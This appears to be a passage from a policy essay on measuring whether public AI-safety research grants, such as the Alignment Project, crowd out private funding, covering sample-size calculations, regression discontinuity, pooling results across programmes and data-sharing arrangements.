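Records that cover only some of a grantee's funders would mislead an evaluator. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for the commitments that FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, received in 2025, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one of them had cut its grant because of public money and another had made up the difference, an evaluator who asked only the first funder would have reported crowding out.

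Only winners have to send reports, so the agency should require all applicants to agree to complete a short annual return, and pay the unsuccessful ones for doing so. At £1,000 a year for five years, the 41 near-winners would cost £205,000, less than 1% of the fund.

AISI staff also worked with everyone on the shortlist, including the near-winners, for several weeks to improve their proposals, and being on the shortlist may itself impress a foundation. Comparing winners with near-winners therefore measures the effect of the grant alone and misses any benefit the programme gave all 101.

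### How many applicants it takes

A common rule for the number of applicants needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome normally varies between applicants. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With 60 winners and 60 near-winners, the smallest detectable effect is √(16/60) = 0.52 standard deviations. With the 41 near-winners that the Alignment Project actually has, it is about 0.57.

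To see what that means for β, suppose that private income over the following years has a standard deviation of £1 million among applicants and the grant is £450,000. Full crowding out would lower a winner's private income by £450,000, or 0.45 standard deviations. Sixty winners and 60 near-winners would be too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

Adjusting for past income removes much of the variation between groups, because those that raised a lot last year usually raise a lot this year. If the correlation between the two years' incomes is 0.8, the adjustment reduces the unexplained standard deviation to £600,000.

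| β | Private money lost per winner | Applicants needed per group | The same, allowing for past income |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | £450,000 | about 80 | about 30 |
| −0.5 | £225,000 | about 320 | about 110 |
| −0.25 | £112,500 | about 1,260 | about 460 |

With this correction, the Alignment Project would be just large enough to detect a β of −0.76, the estimate for American charities. It would probably be too small to detect −0.5, so a null result would be weak evidence that the grants had displaced no private funding.

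These figures are also optimistic because they assume that winners and near-winners are alike except for the grant. A regression discontinuity also has to estimate how income changes with the score, so it often needs two to four times as many applicants. The agency could avoid that by funding the best proposals outright and drawing lots among those close to the cut-off. But if it drew lots for 20 grants among 40 proposals, the groups would be so small that the smallest detectable effect would rise to 0.89 standard deviations.

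Displacement is even harder to detect when the recipient is large. A £450,000 grant to FAR.AI would equal about 2% of the commitments it received in 2025, so normal changes in its income would hide any reaction from other funders. The evaluator could leave out applicants whose income is more than, say, ten times the grant, and instead ask their funders directly whether the grant affected their giving. They would need to set this limit before seeing the results, because dropping large groups afterwards could produce almost any answer.

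### Combining several programmes

No single programme is likely to reach the numbers in the table soon, but several together might. Four programmes of the Alignment Project's size, each with 60 winners and 60 near-winners, could detect a β of about −0.34 after allowing for past income. Ten such programmes could detect a β of about −0.22. The British fund, the multi-agent call and America's AI Forge would be a reasonable start if they all kept the same records.

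Each programme would estimate its own β, and the combined estimate would give more weight to the more precise results. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the standard error. Suppose one programme finds −0.6 with a standard error of 0.4, and another finds 0 with a standard error of 0.2. The weights are 6.25 and 25, so the combined estimate is

(6.25 × −0.6 + 25 × 0) / 31.25 = −0.12

with a standard error of 0.18. If the programmes' results differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should report the spread instead of relying on the average. A fund for university theorists and one for start-ups may well have different βs, and with enough programmes the differences would be more useful to a ministry than the average.

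Programmes would need to agree beforehand on a definition of private money and the years to cover, and to express each score as a distance from that programme's cut-off. They would also need a common identifier for each applicant, because a group that narrowly missed one public grant may win another a month later. If the evaluator treated that group as having no public money, the comparison would understate the effect of both grants. Scores and accounts are sensitive, so a university or a statistics office should hold them, and funders should see only the combined results.

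Private funds could also contribute data. The platform grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 projects this year, out of 581 applications. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 proposals, so at least 58 endorsed proposals went without a grant. Their later funding would show how often a sound proposal that one funder turns down gets money from another, though not how private donors react to public money. Together with the 41 near-winners in Britain, they would make a sample of about 100, and following them would take little more than an annual email.
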